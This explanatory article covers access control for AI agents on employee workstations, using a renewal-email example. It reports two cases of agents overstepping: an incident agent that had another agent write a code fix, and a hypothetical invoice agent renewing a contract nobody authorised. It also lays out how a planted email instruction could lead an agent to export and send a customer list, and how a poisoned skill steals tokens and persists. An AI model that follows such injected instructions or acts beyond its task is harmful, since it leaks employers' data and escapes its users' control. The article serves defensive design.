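# Least privilege and session segregation for AI agents on employee workstations

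## What is at issue when an agent uses an employee's PC?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, a web browser or a whole desktop. Unlike a chatbot that only returns text, an agent can open a web page, fill in a form and submit it. When a company runs an agent on an employee's own PC, the machine is already signed in to most of what the employee uses, including email, chat, customer records and sometimes payroll. Unless someone has restricted the agent, it can use all of them. How much of that access the agent should have, and what should separate it from the rest, are old questions in computer security that now apply to a new kind of program.

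For example, an account manager at a firm that sells software subscriptions might have four services open in her browser: email, team chat, the CRM (customer relationship management system, which holds the firm's customer records) and the HR system, where she booked leave earlier. One customer's contract is about to run out, so she asks an agent on her PC to draft the renewal email using her mail thread with that customer and the customer's CRM record. The agent needs to read one thread and one record and write one draft, which she will check and send herself. It needs nothing from chat or HR, and no other customer's record.

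### How an agent works

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineering article about the company's coding agent, describes a repeating cycle at the centre of every AI agent. A program adds the user's request to a set of written instructions and sends both to the model. The model returns either a reply for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as searching a mailbox for a name. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model, repeating this until the model returns a reply. The renewal email might take five rounds: search the mailbox, open the thread, find the customer in the CRM, read the record, write the draft.

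Engineers call the program that runs this cycle the harness. It connects the model to its instructions, its tools and the environment it acts in. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* defines the harness as the loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls to the right infrastructure, and uses a separate word, sandbox, for the place where the model runs code and edits files. Usage varies (OpenAI at one point treats "agent" and "harness" as synonyms), but it is useful to distinguish the harness from the model, because the model only produces text and the harness acts on the PC. By producing the right text, the model can get the harness to open any file, window or login the harness has access to. Swapping the model doesn't change this. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) points out that OpenAI's harness does not depend on one particular model.

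A harness can access the CRM by operating the screen as a person would, which lets the agent use every button on the page. It can also use a connector, a link through which the agent calls a service's defined functions, such as "read this record". The agent can then use only the functions that the connector's builders included.

Much of the trouble with agents arises because the result of each action in the cycle goes into the same text as the user's request. The model therefore reads the customer's emails alongside the account manager's instructions. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares this with an old weakness of computers, which keep programs and data in the same memory, and with web injection attacks, which exploit a similar mix-up. The equivalent attack on agents is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content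 the agent reads and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

### What it means to be logged in

A website needs a way to link each request from a browser to the earlier ones. When the account manager signs in to the CRM, it checks her password, and perhaps a code from her phone, then sends her browser a cookie, a small piece of data that typically contains a long random string. The browser stores the cookie and automatically returns it with every later request. The CRM looks up the string and treats the request as hers. This logged-in state is called a service session, and it can last for hours or weeks.

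Single sign-on lets a user log in once to reach many services. The firm's identity service verifies the account manager once, and email, chat, the CRM and HR each accept its confirmation and start their own sessions. After she enters her password in the morning, she may be able to open a service she has not used all month without entering a password again.

Programs that work outside the browser usually authenticate with tokens, which are digital credentials used in place of a password. A token can have a scope that limits what it allows, such as reading contacts but not sending mail. Browser sessions seldom have such narrow limits, so whoever holds the account manager's CRM cookie can usually do whatever she can do in the CRM.

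Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) described this arrangement well before the web existed, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which set out principles that much of access control still rests on. The paper's first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, pictures a guard at a door. Some guards check each person against a list of names, while others admit anyone who presents a valid ticket. Most real systems combine the two. A guard with a list at the entrance hands out temporary tickets, which the guards further inside accept. Single sign-on and cookies follow that pattern closely. Saltzer and Schroeder also saw its drawback. A guard who accepts tickets doesn't know how the holder got one, so it can be hard to establish afterwards who was responsible. A request that carries the account manager's cookie ordinarily looks like her request, whether she or the agent made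 it.

Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted systems to check every access to every object, and they were wary of designs that save time by remembering an earlier check. A service session relies on a remembered check of the user's identity at login. The CRM may still check, on each request, whether the account manager has permission to open that record, but it does not check again whether the request comes from her.

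A desktop session is something else: an operating system's separate working environment for one account, with its own screen, clipboard and processes. Two people with accounts on the same PC each get one. The two kinds of session can come apart. An agent might have a desktop session to itself and still hold the account manager's service sessions, because she signed in there on its behalf. Or it might share her desktop but use a browser profile with no logins, in which case it has no HR cookie but can perhaps read what she copies to the clipboard. (To confuse matters, Anthropic uses "session" for the log of everything that happens in an agent's run.)

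### Least privilege, and why companies settled for job roles

Least privilege is one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper. They wrote that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that a program's error can do less harm when the program has less access. They also pointed out that when fewer programs hold a privilege, there are fewer to audit if someone misuses it. Zhang and colleagues also specify a time limit, so that any extra right ends with the action that required it.

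The principle applies to people too. Saltzer and Schroeder suggested that someone who looks after valuable information could identify himself as a different "principal", their word for the entity that a system holds accountable, when using the computer for an unrelated purpose. This would help prevent accidents because only one of his two principals could open the valuable files. The renewal email is a reasonable modern example. During that task, the account manager would benefit from an identity that can read only one thread and one record.

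Companies mostly grant permissions by job role rather than by task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) explains that re-provisioning a person for every task would take too much time and coordination. An employee would have to file one request for access to a customer's record and another, perhaps twenty minutes later, to have it removed. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) gives a technical reason as well. Systems that attach a list of authorised users to each file or record work only while the lists stay current. This pushes designers towards granting access to users who come and go slowly, such as employees with accounts, rather than to individual running programs.

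A role therefore has to cover everything its holder might need. Noyan used an invented company with six departments and fifteen permissions, with each permission weighted from 1 to 3 by risk and a possible total of 31. The customer success staff, whose duties include sending renewal proposals, held permissions totalling 21, while engineering and security each held 26. Because the company is invented and one researcher chose the weights, these numbers illustrate the breadth of a role but are little evidence of how broad roles are in real firms.

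The compromise was tolerable with people, partly because permission was never the only restraint. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that contracts or ignorance can supply some of the protection that the computer does not. The account manager could open hundreds of records that are none of her business, but she mostly leaves them alone because she is busy and could lose her job. An agent that inherits her role gets her permissions without those restraints.

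### The confused deputy

A program can also do harm without misbehaving. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a "nearly true" case from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare's staff had given the compiler permission to write in its own home directory so that it could record statistics there on how people used the programming language. The billing file was in the same directory. A customer learned that file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

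Every permission check worked as designed. The customer had no right to access the billing file, but the compiler did, and the compiler had no way to indicate on whose behalf it was writing. According to Hardy, it drew authority from both the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not keep the two apart. A program is called a confused deputy when someone without access to a resource tricks it into using its own legitimate access for them.

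The obvious fixes work poorly. Making the compiler refuse every filename in its home directory would block some legitimate requests, while refusing only the billing file would leave the other sensitive files there exposed. Tymshare let a program declare which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A customer would then have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, which he could do only if he already had one.

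Miller and colleagues call the condition behind the story ambient authority. This is access a program can use merely because of where it runs, without being granted it for the task and without selecting it. They compare it to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone permitted to enter. A browser that attaches cookies automatically works this way. When the agent goes to the HR system's address, the page opens without the agent having to choose a credential.

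The agent in the account manager's browser is in much the same position as the compiler. It acts with the authority of her sessions, but the names, addresses and links it acts on may come from the mail thread, part of which an outsider wrote. Miller and colleagues blame confused deputies on this combination of permission from one party and a target from another. The drafting software itself need not be faulty. Hardy found that the code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until staff gave the compiler its extra permission. Likewise, an agent that is harmless with pasted text can become dangerous once someone runs it in a logged-in browser.

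Removing ambient authority does not fully solve the problem. Miller and colleagues warn that a program with separate keys can still go wrong if it tries every key until one works. It has to keep track of what each key is for. With an agent, some of that record is in the text the model reads, where a planted instruction can conflict with it.

### What the agent may do and what it can touch

Least privilege limits what the agent may do, and session segregation limits which sessions and data it can access while doing it. Segregation keeps the agent's service sessions and desktop session separate from the employee's and from those of other tasks. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, read strictly, covers both, because a cookie the agent can access is also a privilege. In practice, a CRM administrator sets the permissions and the IT department decides where the agent runs, so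 a firm can easily set up one correctly and overlook the other.

Suppose the firm issues the agent a CRM token that can only read this one customer's record, and runs the agent in the account manager's everyday browser. The token follows least privilege, but the agent can still reach her HR session in another tab. Now suppose the agent works on a virtual machine, a simulated computer with a clean browser and none of her logins, but signs in to the CRM as an administrator. It cannot reach her HR session or her chat, but it can delete every customer record in the CRM.

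Segregation also has a precedent among the eight principles. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to minimise the mechanisms that several users share, because anything shared is a possible path for information between them. A shared clipboard or browser profile could be such a path.

Anthropic encountered this difference in its own hosted agent service. An early design ran the model's code in the same container as the credentials, so an injected instruction could expose them just by getting the model to read its own environment. Anthropic moved the tokens out of the sandbox instead of narrowing their scope, the obvious fix, because it thought narrowing relied on a guess about what an increasingly capable model could not do with a limited token. For custom tools, a proxy now fetches the credential from a vault and makes the call, so the agent never handles the credential. This should stop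 an attacker from stealing the token, but someone still has to decide which calls the proxy will make, which is a question of least privilege.

Zhang and colleagues propose a design that combines both ideas. It uses a new agent for each task and removes it at the end, so that a planted instruction does not carry over to the next task. A filter gives the agent only the data the task requires, which limits the data exposed to a planted instruction during the task.

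An agent's reach is the data, actions and destinations available to it, and its blast radius is the harm still possible with the enforced controls in place. Permissions, segregation and egress control all reduce the blast radius. Egress control limits the network destinations to which the agent's environment can send data. If the account manager's agent has a token for one record, a copy of one thread and a clean browser, and the separation holds, the worst result of the renewal task is a misleading draft and a leak of one customer's information.

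## What can the agent reach through the open sessions?

How much of the account manager's access an agent inherits depends on how it reaches her services. An agent on her PC has six common routes: operating the screen and keyboard, working through a browser extension or a browser with a built-in agent, attaching to a browser that is already running, reading local files and stored tokens, running commands, and calling connectors. Many products combine several. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, tries a connector first, then a browser, and operates the screen only when neither works, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*. That order is good for speed and accuracy, but it also means the agent moves to broader access whenever a narrower route is missing. A firm that has reviewed only the connectors may therefore not know most of what the agent can do.

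### Screen and browser

An agent that controls the screen receives screenshots and responds with clicks and keystrokes, so it can do whatever the employee's open apps allow, including use any service her browser is signed in to. According to OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the guide to this feature in the company's Codex agent, websites may treat the agent's clicks and form submissions as coming from the user's own account. Much of the feature's usefulness comes from these open sessions, and OpenAI advises people to sign in beforehand to the services they want Codex to use so that runs go more smoothly.

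Several controls limit what the agent can reach. On a Mac, the user must grant Codex one system permission to see the screen and another to click and type. Codex then asks before it uses each app. It cannot operate a terminal (a window for typing commands), log in as an administrator or approve the Mac's own security prompts. Claude also asks for permission for each app, and Anthropic blocks some apps by default, such as trading platforms. But Anthropic warns that once the user has approved an app, Claude's clicks in it do not go through the permission checks that apply to other Cowork tools.

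Per-app permission is a coarse limit. If the account manager approves her everyday browser, that one approval can cover mail, the CRM and HR. Approving some other apps gives even broader access. The command-line version of Claude's screen control shows users a warning that approving a terminal is equivalent to giving shell access, and that approving Finder, the Mac's file manager, lets Claude read or write any file, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*. In that version, Claude can look at browsers but not click in them, so it could read the CRM but not change it. An approved app can also open one that the user never approved. In Anthropic's example, a link in an email app opens in Chrome. Anthropic can hide the Chrome window from Claude but cannot stop the link from opening, so the browser still contacts the site.

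Locking the computer may not stop the agent, because Codex can operate approved apps on a Mac while the screen is off and locked, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026). The lock screen keeps colleagues out of the account manager's sessions while she is at lunch, but with this feature on, the agent can keep using them. Administrators can stop employees from turning the feature on, but the restriction does not affect anyone who has already done so, according to OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*. Anthropic does not currently offer screen control on its Team and Enterprise plans, so a firm's employees are more likely to use Anthropic's version through a personal subscription.

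A browser extension works inside the employee's own browser profile and so inherits its cookies. OpenAI built one for tasks that require signing in to sites such as Gmail, Salesforce (a widely used CRM) and internal tools. During installation, Chrome may ask the user to let the extension read and change all her data on all websites, as well as her browsing history on every signed-in device, according to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*. Codex itself asks before it uses each new website, unless the user has turned those questions off. It asks by host, the part of a web address that identifies the site, so she can allow mail and block HR, but she can't limit it to certain customers' records within a site. Administrators can restrict both OpenAI's extension and Anthropic's Claude extension to a list of approved sites, which has the same limitation. Claude's extension may also accidentally read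 more than the task needs, because it takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, and Anthropic notes that anything visible there becomes part of the conversation.

A browser with a built-in agent may start with no logins. The one in OpenAI's ChatGPT desktop app does not use the employee's Chrome profile, though she can sign in to sites there. She may also be able to import cookies and passwords from her usual browser, which could carry over her open sessions, unless an administrator has blocked this with a setting OpenAI provides. Atlas, a separate browser that OpenAI has since deprecated, let its agent use logged-in sites but not other apps or the file system.

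An agent gets the broadest browser access by attaching to a browser that is already running, through the debugging connection that programmers use to inspect web pages. Google offers a tool that gives coding agents this connection. The attached agent can access all data in the browser profile, including open tabs and cookies, according to Google's *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect*. One suggested use is an internal dashboard behind single sign-on. The user has to enable the connection in Chrome and click Allow each time the tool requests it, and Chrome displays a banner while the connection is active, according to Google's *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP* (2025).

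Harris (2025), in *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security*, reported that attackers were increasingly using remote debugging to steal cookies. From version 136, Chrome therefore ignored the older commands for turning on remote debugging with the user's default profile. The consent dialog makes it harder to attach to the browser in secret, but it does not restrict the agent to particular sessions. An employee who approves the connection gives the agent access to the HR session along with every other open session.

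### Files, commands and connectors

An agent that can read local files does so through the employee's operating system account, so it keeps this access even when she signs out of her services. If she exported a customer list to her Downloads folder last quarter, the agent can read it without accessing the CRM. Programs also store credentials on the PC. Google strengthened Chrome's protection of stored cookies in 2024, and Harris then saw a substantial fall in the account hijacking this was meant to prevent, but some programs' tokens are less well protected.

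Some agents hold many credentials by design. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, studied four agents of the same type as OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and extend with add-ons. To work for a user, OpenClaw needs her account credentials, her local files and keys for online services. In all four, the check on file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that handles incoming text, so an attacker who gained control of that code would face no separately protected barrier to the files.

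Through a command shell, the program that runs typed commands, the agent can run any program the employee can and reach any online service where a command-line tool is already signed in. An agent on the account manager's PC may open a shell even if she never does. The main barrier is a sandbox. According to OpenAI, the default sandbox for Codex on a user's machine keeps network access off unless the user enables it. With network access on, the agent can collect data through the shell and send it out. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies' security chiefs, warns that a shell with unrestricted outbound network access can bypass higher-level controls.

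Connectors usually give the agent the least access, because it gets only the functions that someone has built and enabled. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), by Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes the controls in Cowork. An administrator enables each connector for the organisation, and each employee then authorises her own account. The administrator can also remove single actions, so that the agent can draft an email but not send it. These controls limit the agent's actions more than its access to data, since a mail connector with a search function normally searches the whole mailbox. A connector's reach can also grow after the firm has approved it. OpenAI points out that an update may add a write action to a read-only connector.

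### When a block covers only one route

When an administrator removes "delete" from the CRM connector, the Delete button is still on the CRM's web page. Clinton similarly points out that an agent whose connector cannot delete anything might still delete part of a live system through an engineer's browser or command-line tool. A limit that the CRM enforces on the account would apply whichever route the agent took.

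Tests on coding agents suggest that the same problem exists inside a single product. Operating-system designers have spent five decades working out how to keep programs from interfering with each other. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for counterparts in today's agents to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. They judged that 11 had carried over intact and 65 were missing. In most of the other 40, the function existed but its protection depended on the model following an instruction, or on a check that another path bypassed.

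Ring 0 is a processor's most privileged level, where the core of an operating system runs. Li and colleagues use the term as a metaphor in their title, since the agent gets the authority of the user's account and not control of the processor. They mean that the agent has no less privileged level for material it should not trust. A request from the user and a sentence in a downloaded file can both lead to actions with the user's full authority.

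They also tested 25 of the mechanisms in 13 experiments on three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Broadly, they found that permission checks applied to individual tools rather than to the agent as a whole, so an agent blocked in one tool could sometimes get the same result through another. Helper agents had the same permissions as the agent that started them. Of the 25 results, 16 matched the earlier analysis, 7 made it more precise and 2 changed a verdict from missing to partly present.

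The headline numbers rest on limited evidence. Li and colleagues judged 84 of the mechanisms only from their own analysis of documentation and design. "Missing" means that they found no counterpart, and the count gives a missing debugger the same weight as a missing privilege boundary. They calculate that at least half the mechanisms would still be missing if the untested verdicts changed at the same rate as the tested ones. But they chose the 25 mechanisms they tested deliberately, so that rate may not apply to the rest. They used only one model, in runs with no user at the keyboard, and excluded browser and computer-use agents, the kinds the account manager is most likely to use. Their results are a good reason to check each route separately, but they don't measure what an agent in her browser can do.

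### What each service adds

Many services verify who someone is by emailing a password-reset link or sign-in code. An agent that can read the whole mailbox may be able to request a reset, read the reply, and enter accounts that were never open on the PC, such as a supplier's portal. Requiring a phone or a physical key at login largely prevents this for a firm's main services, but employees often have outside accounts that still depend on email. If the agent can also send email, it can write in the account manager's name and reply in her existing threads, where customers expect to hear from her.

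Colleagues who get a chat message from an employee's account have little reason to doubt it, and they may answer a question or open a file when they would refuse a stranger's request. Through chat, the agent can therefore indirectly do some of what those colleagues can do. Many chat services also let a firm invite guests from other companies, so a post can leave the firm without anyone sending an email.

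An agent can also act through other agents that it can message. Clinton describes an Anthropic agent that helped to manage incidents. It could read logs, use Slack (a chat service) and draft a document. In November 2025, Anthropic gave it a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent noticed that it had found the cause of the fault and that no human had arrived yet, so it asked another agent over Slack to write a fix. A person reviewed the code before it went live. This is a single case reported by the company involved, and the behaviour was helpful, but permission to post messages let the agent start a change to code that it could not edit itself.

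The main concern with the CRM is how many records the agent can read or change. The account manager usually opens one record at a time, but CRMs also have reports and exports. If her role includes export, the agent can put the firm's whole customer list into one file about as easily as it can read one record. Bulk editing would similarly let it change many records at once. Turning export off helps, although an agent can still go through the records one by one, however tedious that would be for a person.

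Access through an HR session varies more than through the others because people with very different roles use the same login page. Ordinary staff can usually see their own pay, address, leave and bank details, and may be able to change the account their salary goes to. A manager may also see the team's reviews and salaries and approve their requests. HR staff may be able to open and change every employee's file. The firm can therefore learn little from "HR system" in a list of the agent's services until it knows whose session it is. The account manager's session is probably the least dangerous kind for the firm, though the agent could still cost her a month's pay by changing the account her salary goes to.

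### Services that were not yet open

Because of single sign-on, the agent can reach more than the open tabs show. Suppose the account manager's browser holds no valid cookie for the expenses system. If the agent opens the expenses system, it redirects the browser to the firm's identity service, where her morning login is still active, and a new service session starts without a password. While that login lasts, the agent may be able to enter any application the firm has connected to the identity service and assigned to her, including ones she has forgotten about.

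This also means that signing out of HR alone before starting the agent may not help, because the identity service may sign the browser back in on the next visit. Some firms require a fresh code or a fingerprint for sensitive applications such as payroll, which should stop the agent unless she supplies it. Checking that the request comes from a company PC won't stop the agent, because it is running on one. The site-by-site questions in Codex's extension do help, because the expenses system is a new host for Codex even though she doesn't need to log in again. If she has turned those questions off, she may not notice that the agent has opened anything.

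### Counting the reach in the renewal task

Counting pairs of service and action gives a rough measure of how far the account manager's access exceeds what the renewal email needs. The four services and four kinds of action (read, change, send or share, delete) make 16 pairs. The entries below are illustrative, and her actual access depends on her role and on how the firm has set up each service.

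| Service | Read | Change | Send or share | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Needed: the thread with the customer | Needed: one new draft | Write to anyone in her name | Remove messages |
| Chat | Search channels and private messages | Edit her earlier posts | Post to colleagues and outside guests | Remove her posts |
| CRM | Needed: the customer's record | Alter prices or contract dates | Share a customer list | Remove records |
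| HR | See her pay and address | Alter her bank details | Pass on a payslip | Cancel a leave request |

The task needs only three of the 16 pairs: reading mail, creating a mail draft and reading the CRM. Granting even these three without narrowing them would give the agent more access than it needs, because "read mail" would cover the whole mailbox, including every reset link, when the agent needs only one thread.

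OpenAI advises companies to review capabilities in combination, because access to sensitive data together with a way to send it outside creates a disclosure path. A table of single permissions does not show these paths. The agent can read four sources and has three outlets: email, chat with outside guests, and any web page, where it could type data into a form. This makes 12 disclosure routes. Closing one outlet removes four of them, while closing one source removes three.

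Single sign-on can quickly increase the number of routes. If the agent uses it to open the firm's online file storage, where employees can create public links, the storage becomes both a fifth source and a fourth outlet, which makes 20 routes. The count is also crude because it gives a payslip and a customer list equal weight and leaves out disclosure within the firm, such as salaries posted in an internal channel.

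### From reach to completed effect

OpenAI's August 2026 guide separates three measures of what an agent could do. The reachable surface is what the agent can reach, and the effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible under enforced controls. The maximum completed effect is the most serious result the agent can bring about before a person or a separate control has to decide whether it may continue.

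An agent may be able to take actions that nobody authorised. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices, notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewing means entering into a contract, which was not part of its task.

In the account manager's case, suppose first that the agent works in her everyday browser and needs no approvals. Its reach is all 16 pairs and 12 routes, plus whatever single sign-on opens. No enforced control reduces the harm, so the blast radius is as large as the reach allows. The maximum completed effect might be a stranger obtaining the firm's customer list. Deleting the records would be more conspicuous, but the firm could perhaps restore them from a backup, while it cannot recall a copied list.

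If the firm requires her approval for every outgoing email, four routes need her consent, but the eight through chat and web pages do not. The agent can still read as much as before, and the maximum completed effect is the same because the agent can still put the customer list on a web page. OpenAI discusses a similar agent, which summarises customer cases and drafts replies, and concludes that approval before sending does not undo a sensitive read or prevent disclosure through another permitted path.

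Finally, suppose the agent can only read one thread and one record and create one draft, with no chat or web access. The maximum completed effect is a bad draft in her mailbox, since sending it is her decision. The blast radius is somewhat larger, because she might send the draft without reading it closely. The customer could then receive the wrong price, or learn from an internal CRM note how big a discount the firm would accept.

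## How does that access lead to harm?

An agent's access to all of the account manager's logins becomes harmful when it is used for a purpose she did not intend. Without such misuse, the agent could write renewal emails for months and do no damage. Misuse can happen in three ways: an outsider may manipulate the agent through content it reads, an add-on that she or the agent installed may contain malicious code, or the agent may exceed its task with no attacker involved.

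*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) divides the risks of OpenClaw-like agents in much the same way, but adds a fourth class for ordinary software weaknesses such as poor authentication and leaked tokens. The paper is conceptual and reports no tests, but the distinctions are useful because the causes call for different controls. A model that ignores every planted instruction doesn't protect against an add-on whose code runs without involving the model, and screening incoming email won't stop an agent from misreading its user's request. Limits on access help in all three cases because they work regardless of why the agent went wrong.

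### From a customer's email to the customer list

Suppose a criminal has taken over the mailbox of someone at the customer's firm. He replies in the existing thread with an ordinary question about the renewal and a planted instruction. The sender's address is genuine, so the account manager has no reason to be suspicious. Clinton counts any content that an attacker could plausibly write or alter as untrusted, including all outside email. By that definition the thread is untrusted, even if she has been writing to this customer for years.

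The attacker has to complete several stages to get the customer list, and a control at any stage could stop the attack or limit the damage.

| Stage | What happens in the renewal task | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The criminal's message arrives in the thread | A mail filter that recognises the planted text |
| Reading | The agent opens the thread, and the message joins the text the model works from | A narrower selection, such as only the messages the account manager picks |
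| Acceptance | The model treats the planted instruction as part of its task | The model's training, or a separate classifier that screens what it reads |
| Collection | The agent opens the CRM's reports page and exports the customer list | A CRM permission that covers only this customer's record |
| Disclosure | The agent sends the list in a reply to the thread | Permission to draft but not send, or her approval of each outgoing email |
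| Aftermath | The agent finishes the draft and tells her it is ready | Monitoring that flags the export, although the data may already have left |

The controls at delivery and acceptance have to recognise hostile text, so they fail when an attacker finds wording they miss. A standing instruction to ignore commands in emails has the same weakness. Pirch and colleagues point out that only the model interprets such guidance, so later text can override it. All four agents they tested put trusted and untrusted content into one shared context.

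The controls at collection and disclosure can work even when nobody has noticed the attack. A CRM that blocks exports from the agent's account will still block them when the model is following an attacker's instructions. Clinton considers egress control the strongest defence against injection, because an attacker who has manipulated the agent still has to get the data out. Egress control would leave a gap here, since the firm has to allow email and the criminal is reading the replies. For an agent that handles email and also reads web search results, Clinton recommends letting it create drafts but having a person review anything that goes outside the company. Review would work better here, provided the account manager notices the attachment.

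She may not notice anything else. If the agent sent the list separately and then wrote a good renewal email, she can't tell from the draft that the list was exported.

### How often injection succeeds in tests

Testers measure prompt injection by planting instructions in simulated emails, web pages and files and counting how often the agent carries them out. The results depend heavily on whether the attacker is adaptive, meaning it can revise an attack after seeing it fail, and on whether the developer's safeguards are on. In late 2025, Anthropic tested its browser agent against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, also covers browser use against adaptive attackers.

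VentureBeat reported figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 on computer use, in which the agent operates the whole screen. TheSpaceLab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives Opus 5's browser results and its score on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security firm. The benchmark draws on a set of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, tools and screens.

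| Model and setting | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser | 100 per environment | Off | 8.0% of attempts |
| Opus 4.5, browser | 100 per environment | On | 1.4% of attempts |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Opus 5, browser | 129 scenarios | Off | 3.7% |
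| Opus 5, browser | 129 scenarios | On | 0% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | Off | 0.2% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Off | 2.0% |

The 129 scenarios behind Opus 5's zero are too few to confirm the headline it prompted, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If attacks actually succeeded 2.3% of the time, 129 independent scenarios would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. The result also depends on safeguards in Anthropic's software. One checks the content Claude reads for signs of injection, and another reviews risky actions before they take effect. A company that runs the same model in a different harness may have neither.

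The computer-use results for Opus 4.6 were much worse. Even with safeguards on, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded more often than not. Later models seem to do better. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's results, puts the success rate of a single computer-use attack on Claude Mythos Preview at about 0.4%, though it also gives an inconsistent figure of 0.1%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the card, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

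Tests by outsiders are less favourable. The security vendor PromptArmor built *FrontierBreach* from realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and added attacks modelled on ones it had seen in use. Against Opus 5, 10.0% of the attacks succeeded, with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. The rate was 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 91.4% for Grok 4.5 and 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon, the lowest of any model tested. The leaderboard labels these results "k=5", which probably means five runs of each case. PromptArmor has an interest in high numbers, because it sells protection against such attacks and set out to find ones that work on leading models, while Anthropic has the opposite interest.

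Still, the gap between 2.0% and 10.0% for the same model suggests that results depend heavily on the choice of tasks and attacks. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a researcher got Claude Code to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time by asking it to summarise a web page. Anthropic responded that the product was working as designed. A firm can't take a model's benchmark score as the rate for its own agents.

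### Many attempts at a low rate

Even a very low success rate can matter if there are enough attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If 500 planted emails reached the firm's agents in a year, and each succeeded at the lowest single-attempt rate for Opus 5 (0.2%), the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.998^500, or about 63%.

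Attempts are independent if knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the next, which is rarely true of real attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports measured success rates against Opus 4.5 of 4.7% for a single strong attack, 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for 100. The formula predicts about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. It overestimates the risk from repetition, probably because in some situations none of the tester's attacks work, however many attempts are made.

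With 500 attempts a year at an average success rate of 0.2%, the expected number of successes is one a year, whether or not the attempts are independent. But the successes may cluster, because the firm's agents probably all run on the same model, so wording that works on the account manager's agent may well work on her colleagues' agents too. The firm might go several years without a success and then have many in a week.

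The 0.2% applies only to messages that carry a serious attack, and most customer email carries none. It also measures whether the agent carries out the planted task in a test without the firm's own limits on exports and outgoing mail. But a criminal who knows which model the firm uses can practise on his own copy of the product before sending anything, and the firm will never see those attempts.

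### Malicious add-ons

OpenClaw and similar agents can install skills, which are packages that explain how to do a task and may include programs. According to Pirch and colleagues, marketplaces offer more than a million skills. In February 2026, VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, documented hundreds of malicious skills.

In the same month, Microsoft published a five-step account of how a poisoned skill could give an attacker lasting control. The account is a hypothetical scenario that Microsoft describes as "plausible".

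1. The attacker publishes the skill in a public registry, perhaps disguised as a useful tool, and promotes it.
2. A developer or the agent installs it because it looks relevant to a task. In a permissive set-up, nobody has to approve the installation.
3. The skill gains access to the agent's stored state, including tokens, cached credentials, past transcripts and the files that guide its future runs.
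4. The attacker uses the tokens to act through the services' normal interfaces, where the activity looks like legitimate automation.
5. The attacker makes the access last by changing settings, for example by adding a scheduled task or giving another app permission to use an account.

An account manager might install a skill that formats renewal quotes. The model could follow the skill's instructions and produce the quote correctly while a program in the same package copies her access tokens. A model that resists prompt injection would not prevent this, because the program does not depend on the model. But if the tokens only give access to one customer's record, that record is all the attacker can reach with them.

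Deleting the skill afterwards would not be enough, because the stolen tokens work until someone revokes them, and a malware scan may not flag the new scheduled task, which is a change to the settings. Microsoft therefore advises companies to rebuild the agent's environment when the agent behaves oddly, and warns that a full backup of OpenClaw's folder also contains its credentials. Microsoft considers OpenClaw unsuitable for an ordinary workstation.

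A skill can be dangerous even if it contains no program. Pirch and colleagues explain that skills are mostly descriptions and that the model selects which tools to use at runtime, so the same skill can lead to different actions in different tasks. Someone who reads a skill before approving it therefore can't be sure what the agent will do with it. Instructions planted in a skill also work much like those planted in an email, and the agent may keep them. Microsoft warns that one successful injection can affect every later run if it can change the agent's saved instructions.

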